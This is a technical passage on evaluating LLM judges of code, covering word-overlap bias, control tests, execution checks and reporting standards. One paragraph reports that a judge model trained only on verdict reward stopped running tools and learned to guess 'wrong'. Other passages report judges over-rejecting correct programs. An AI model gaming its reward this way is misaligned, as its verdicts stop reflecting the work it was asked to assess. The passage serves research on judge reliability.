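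To create the zeros, they paired programs written for one task with a different task that was distant in meaning. They measured the distance D between two task texts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, and chose the new task with probability proportional to exp(D/0.03). Because the divisor is so small, a task at distance 0.9 is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one at 0.6. The finished set has 1,962 programs, of which 330 are mismatched.

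Wang and colleagues measured how well the judges separated these zeros from everything else using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 100% for perfect classification. Most of the LLM judges scored above 75%, while metrics that compare the program's text with a reference solution stayed below 51%. One LLM, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored only 46%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that its long reasoning led it to treat useless code as having potential.

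But the MCC doesn't show how many mismatched programs a judge let through. A judge that gave a zero to all 330 of them and to 629 of the other 1,632 programs would have an MCC of 46%. This could have happened, because the judges in the study were generally too harsh. Conversely, a judge that never gave a zero wrongly could miss 130 of the 330 and still reach 75%. The rejection rate on mismatched pairs would be more useful to anyone repeating the test.

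The same judges were much worse at deciding whether a program worked. With a simple prompt, they reached an MCC of only 35% to 40%, even though the wrong programs included the easy mismatched ones. The others had bugs such as off-by-one errors, swapped operators and missing input checks. Wang and colleagues kept a buggy program only if it failed at least one test. One of these programs converts a phone number to an integer before removing the punctuation.

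When a judge rejects an unrelated program, this is only weak evidence that it reads the code. A program written for a distant task usually shares few words with the task text, so a judge that only counted shared words would also reject it. Accepting such a program is a serious failure, because neither its wording nor its behaviour fits. The control is harder to pass if the researcher chooses similar tasks, for example by pairing a program that returns the longest word with a task to return the shortest. The researcher then has to run tests to confirm that the program fails the new task.

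### Reading the results together

The three types of program are most informative when one judge grades all of them.

| Inserted bug | Harmless edit | Unrelated task | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | The judge notices bugs of the inserted type |
| Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | It is too strict, or distrusts unusual code |
| Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | It recognises the topic or the general approach but misses the bug |
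| Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | It accepts almost anything |

Real judges' results will fall between these rows. The judges that Fedrushkov and colleagues compared seem closest to the one that recognises the approach but misses the bug, while GPT-3.5-turbo on Python was closer to rejecting every edited program.

A judge that relies on overlap would accept both the buggy program and the harmless edit, and reject the unrelated program. But so would a judge that traces the code but fails at a boundary case, or one that matches the code to a familiar algorithm without checking the details. Because the original and the buggy version have almost the same overlap by design, the test can't show how overlap affects the verdict. If the judge accepts the original and rejects the buggy version, something other than overlap must have changed the verdict.

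To find out whether overlap hides bugs, the researcher has to repeat the earlier comparison between task names and synonyms on both the correct and the buggy version of each program. If the judge catches 60 of 100 bugs when the names are synonyms and 45 when they come from the task, the shared names made it miss 15 more bugs. If it catches 50 either way, it misses the remaining 50 for some other reason.

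If task names also raise acceptance of the correct versions by about 15 points, they make the judge more lenient in general. If acceptance of the correct versions stays the same, the names make bugs harder for the judge to detect.

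## Adding execution checks and stating the claim

Running the code is the most dependable remedy if changing a program's names or comments changes the judge's verdict, or if the results are too uncertain to rule that out. A verdict based on a program's output can't depend on the program's overlap with the task text. The remedies below start with the one that needs the fewest resources, and each leaves fewer programs for the next.

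### Parsing and running existing tests

The first check is to parse a Python program or compile a C++ one. This would have caught the extra brackets that Fetanat's strong judge accepted more than half the time. In the contest data, it would have decided the grade for 20 of the 517 submissions.

The next step is to run whatever tests exist, even if they are only the sample inputs in the task text. A program that fails a valid test is wrong, however well its names match the task. Passing is weaker evidence that a program is correct. UOJ-Bench includes 1,046 contest submissions that passed the standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. The judge is still useful for grading the programs that pass.

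Even incomplete tests reduce the errors that overlap causes. In the earlier example, a judge accepts 45 of 100 wrong programs with high overlap and 30 of 100 with low overlap. If the tests catch 80 programs in each group and the judge accepts the rest at the same rates, 9 and 6 wrong programs get through, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 3. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because bugs that the tests miss tend to be harder for a judge to notice too.

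A comparison from outside code grading also favours programmatic checks. *OpenComputer* (2026) had AI agents carry out tasks in desktop software. A hard-coded check of the software's final state matched human graders on 113 of 120 tasks, while an LLM judge working from the agent's actions and screenshots matched them on 95.

### Letting the judge write and run tests

Where good tests don't exist, the judge can write its own, but it has to run them. The prompt that made a judge write tests without running them left much of the wording bias in place.

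In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a judge the problem statement, one program and a sandbox for running code. The judge couldn't see the official tests or a reference solution. It had to submit a verdict and a diagnosis. If it suspected any failure other than a compile error, it also had to submit a short script that generates a counterexample, an input meant to break the program. A separate system then checked that the input was legal and ran both the program and a reference solution on it.

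On one problem about sums in a grid, the judge compared the submission with a brute-force solution on 100,000 random tests and found no mismatch. It then timed the submission at 0.088 seconds on a large input and correctly accepted it.

To evaluate such judges, Deng and colleagues built USACO-Judge from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad. It has 900 C++ programs for 39 problems, written by five LLMs and five human programmers. One third of the programs are correct, and the wrong ones range from failing most tests to being nearly correct. Deng and colleagues also trained their own judge, Arbiter, from the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The table gives percentages, and the last two columns cover only the hard problems.

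| Judge | Runs code | Verdicts right, easy | Verdicts right, hard | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs broken by a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | no | 66.4 | 64.6 | 24.6 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | yes | 85.6 | 65.3 | 61.4 | 45.9 |
| Arbiter | yes | 94.2 | 84.5 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | no | 94.8 | 82.4 | 67.6 | 87.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | no | 94.4 | 90.8 | 80.5 | 92.0 |

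Even with tools, the untrained Qwen model did no better on hard problems than the 67% it would have scored by rejecting every program. Training helped more than tools did on these problems. Over both difficulty levels, training raised the tool-using model's verdict accuracy from 71.4% to 87.4%. Across USACO-Judge and UOJ-Bench together, its success rate at breaking wrong programs rose from 40.6% to 62.7%.

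GPT-5.5 gave the best verdicts on hard problems without running anything, so tools don't make up for a weak model. The comparison doesn't show how much tools add to a strong model, because it includes GPT-5.5 and Claude only without them. Arbiter's advantage is price. Its output cost about half a cent per program, compared with 29 cents for GPT-5.5 and $1.13 for Claude Opus 4.8, not counting input text or the cost of running the tools.

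Arbiter still rejected about a third of the correct hard programs, and GPT-5.5 about a fifth. Arbiter's figures also imply that it accepted roughly 7% of the wrong ones. Although a valid counterexample proves that a program is wrong, failing to find one doesn't prove that it is right. When Deng and colleagues added a training penalty for false acceptance, the share of accepted hard programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs that the judge accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

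Giving a judge tools also doesn't ensure that it uses them. In a trial run, Deng and colleagues rewarded the model only for the right verdict, on training data in which 85% of the programs were wrong. The average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to below one, and accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The model had apparently learned to guess "wrong". In the final reward scheme, correctly rejecting a program earned 0.05 points, and providing an input that broke it earned another 0.75.

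Parsing should stay a separate step even with such a judge. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses and found 65 incorrect. Of these, 21 described the run-time behaviour of a program that didn't compile.

Deng and colleagues didn't test whether shared wording affects Arbiter. A rejection backed by a confirmed counterexample is safe from that influence because the program does fail on that input, but a judge might accept a program after less testing when its names look right. Repeating the comparison of task names with synonyms would test for this, especially if the researcher also counts the tests the judge runs on each version.

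Confirming a counterexample normally takes a reference solution, which many users won't have. Most of Arbiter's valid inputs were smaller than a kilobyte, so a person could at least inspect them. Some of its counterexamples exposed errors in the official verdicts. One program with full marks used zero to mean "no minimum set", although zero was also a legal minimum, and a 14-byte input made it fail.

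### Sending cases to people

Human review is the most expensive remedy, so it has to concentrate on the programs the judge is most likely to get wrong. Reviewing only those with a middling probability of acceptance would miss many errors. DeepSeek was the best of the four judges Amin and colleagues tested at ranking the contest submissions, with a ROC-AUC of 0.92. It still wrongly rejected 30 accepted programs, and gave 27 of them a probability of 0.2 or less.

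A better rule for overlap is to grade each program twice, once as submitted and once with neutral names, and send it to a person if the verdicts differ. Programs that the judge accepted without running any test are also good candidates for human review. Reviewers should check a random sample of the rest, since a judge can be wrong about both versions.

Some judging systems can detect when they have no basis for a verdict. Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, tested a method with three LLM agents on pairs of programs from CodeJudgeBench. One agent assesses a program, another splits the assessment into separate claims, and the third checks the claims without access to the first agent's reasoning. The method picks the program that has more of its claims upheld.

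The method picked the correct program in only 20.7% of pairs, mostly because it declared so many ties. It had often asked identical questions about both programs, so the answers couldn't distinguish them. Withholding a verdict on those pairs was sensible, and it raised accuracy to 36.9% on the half that remained. But the same model was right on 73.4% of all pairs when simply asked which program was correct.

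### Why a more detailed prompt can backfire

Asking the judge to explain itself or propose a fix takes much less work than running code, but can make its verdicts worse. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models only correct programs to judge. GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the HumanEval programs with a yes-or-no prompt, 22.0% when it also had to explain its answer, and 11.0% when it had to explain and fix whatever it rejected. Acceptance fell less for the other two models between the shortest and longest prompts, by 6 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

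A judge that accepted everything would have scored 100% in that study. In the later study, Jin and Chen added buggy programs, which makes the trade-off visible. Each cell shows the percentage of correct HumanEval programs the judge rejected, then the percentage of buggy ones it accepted.

| Judge | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0 | 73.2 / 0 |
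| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 6.7 | 84.1 / 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 4.9 |

With the longest prompt, every judge rejected more correct programs and accepted fewer buggy ones than with the shortest. This was a bad trade for GPT-4o, which accepted only a handful fewer buggy programs but rejected an additional share of the correct ones amounting to nearly half of them. On MBPP, its false rejection rate reached 87.9%.

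Jin and Chen think asking for explanations and fixes makes a model treat the code as if it needs fixing. The order of the prompt may also matter, because the judge had to answer yes or no before explaining, so the explanation couldn't inform the verdict. Among GPT-4o's explanations that contradicted its verdict, 93% supported a program it had just rejected.

In the 2025 study, Jin and Chen also tried two prompts that put the analysis before the verdict and didn't ask for a fix. One had the judge describe what the task requires and what the code does, then compare the two. It raised GPT-4o's acceptance of correct HumanEval programs to 85.4%, but it left Claude's unchanged at 78.0% and lowered Gemini's on MBPP from 66.5% to 62.5%. Because the test included no buggy programs, the gains could partly reflect leniency.

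A more reliable way to use the proposed fix is to run it. In the later study, Jin and Chen ran the original program and the judge's fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed and the fix changed nothing or broke something, they overturned the rejection. Averaged over the five judges, the false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while the false acceptance rate rose by about one percentage point.

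These results look better than they are because the filter had access to the benchmark's own tests. Anyone with tests that good could run them on the submission and skip the judge. The filter would be more useful if it worked with generated tests alone, but the study doesn't report those results separately.

Newer models seem to make far fewer errors, but the prompt can still influence which kind they make. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested whether ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, could tell if answers to 600 difficult questions matched the verified ones. Average accuracy was 96.5% and rarely depended on the prompt. But detailed prompts lowered the share of errors that were false acceptances by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points.

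The task wasn't code, and the judges had the verified answer, which made it much easier than grading a program without a reference. The accuracy may also be somewhat too high, because the correct label for 553 of the questions was the judges' own near-unanimous vote, so an error that nearly all of them shared would count as right. Still, anyone who changes a prompt to reduce dependence on overlap should count both kinds of error again.

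### What to report

A reader can check a claim about overlap only if the study reports the following:

1. **The judge's input.** Publish the exact text sent for each submission, including any point at which a length limit cut it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also asks how the researchers classified refusals and malformed replies. This affects the error rates, since counting an unreadable reply as a rejection adds false rejections.
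2. **Overlap for each submission.** Give word containment, five-word containment and the longest shared passage, next to the same measures for shuffled pairs.
3. **Errors by overlap.** Report false acceptance and false rejection separately for high and low overlap within each problem, with counts and intervals. Say how thorough the tests behind the execution verdicts are.
4. **Both editing tests.** For changes of wording, include how often the verdict changes when the judge grades identical text again. For inserted bugs, include the harmless edits and break the results down by type of bug.
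5. **Models and dates.** Name the judge's exact version, its settings and the dates of the requests, and say who or what wrote the programs.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) contains a broader checklist of 45 questions for any study that uses an LLM judge. It covers several of the same points, including the prompt, the model version and the date of access.

The model's name needs care because a provider can change which model it refers to. Amin and colleagues asked each provider which model it was serving and found that the name `deepseek-reasoner` led to `deepseek-v4-flash`. They could no longer establish which model had answered under that name in their earlier run. With a yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of correct HumanEval programs in Jin and Chen's 2025 study and 26.2% in their later one. The prompt, the programs or the model version could explain the difference,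 and the name "GPT-4o" isn't enough to tell which.

The same judge's error rates can change with the source of the programs. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) used three fixed judges to study patches from 35 versions of a coding agent on 250 real software issues. The judges accepted more of the failed patches when the agent was more capable, perhaps because a better agent's failures look more convincing.

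This undermines a common correction. If a judge accepts a share q of all programs, and its false acceptance rate FA and false rejection rate FR are known, the estimated share of programs that work is

$$\hat p=\frac{q-\mathrm{FA}}{1-\mathrm{FA}-\mathrm{FR}}$$

Suppose the judge had an FA of 0.30 and an FR of 0.10 on an old agent's programs. Half of a new agent's programs work, but the judge now accepts 40% of the failures, with FR unchanged. It therefore accepts 65% of the programs overall, and the formula with the old rates estimates that 58% work instead of 50%. In Li's data, reusing the old version's error rates increased the average error in comparing two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Li recommends checking a sample of current outputs from both versions instead. An overlap result should also be rechecked on current outputs after any change of judge or of the model that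 writes the code.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

Chehbouni and colleagues use a definition from measurement theory in which a score is valid if people can meaningfully interpret it in terms of the concept it is meant to measure. Claims about overlap involve several concepts, and evidence for a claim about one often doesn't support a claim about another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
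|---|---|
| Long passages were not copied | The longest shared passage for every submission, measured on the saved prompt without starter code |
| The judge's errors don't increase with overlap in this dataset | Both error rates at high and low overlap within problems, with narrow intervals and thorough tests |
| Shared wording has little effect on the verdict | Task names and comments compared with synonyms and paraphrases, on correct and wrong programs, with repeated grading |
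| The judge assesses function | The evidence for little effect of wording, plus detection of many types of bug, acceptance of harmless edits and rejection of programs for similar tasks |

The claim about copying is the easiest to establish, but it provides no evidence about how the judge works. The claim about errors describes a pattern in one collection of programs, and another cause could produce or hide that pattern. Only the editing experiments support a causal claim about wording.

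Even then, "little effect" is a safer claim than "no effect". Suppose that among 200 wrong programs, replacing synonyms with names from the task turns 9 rejections into acceptances and 7 acceptances into rejections. False acceptance rises by 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 5. This rules out an increase of 10 points but not one of 4. The researcher should decide before the test how large an effect would matter.

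No test can fully establish that a judge assesses function, because the judge may detect every type of bug in the test and miss one that nobody inserted. The claim is defensible if it is limited to the programs and bugs tested. Running the code doesn't show that the judge assesses function either. If a test suite catches most wrong programs before the judge sees them, the whole system may be accurate even though the judge still relies on names in the code.

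Here is an invented sentence of the overstated kind:

> The mean edit distance between prompts and programs was 0.98, so the judge's verdicts reflect understanding of the code and not surface overlap.

The distance doesn't support any of the four claims, since a short program copied from a long prompt can also score 0.98. With results from the tests above, again invented, the researcher could write:

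Apart from starter code, no program shared more than 40 consecutive characters with the judge's prompt. On 200 wrong programs, naming identifiers with the task's words rather than synonyms changed the false acceptance rate by 1 percentage point (95% interval −3 to 5). In November 2026, the judge rejected 170 of 200 programs with an inserted off-by-one error or swapped operator, and 8 of 200 with a harmless edit.
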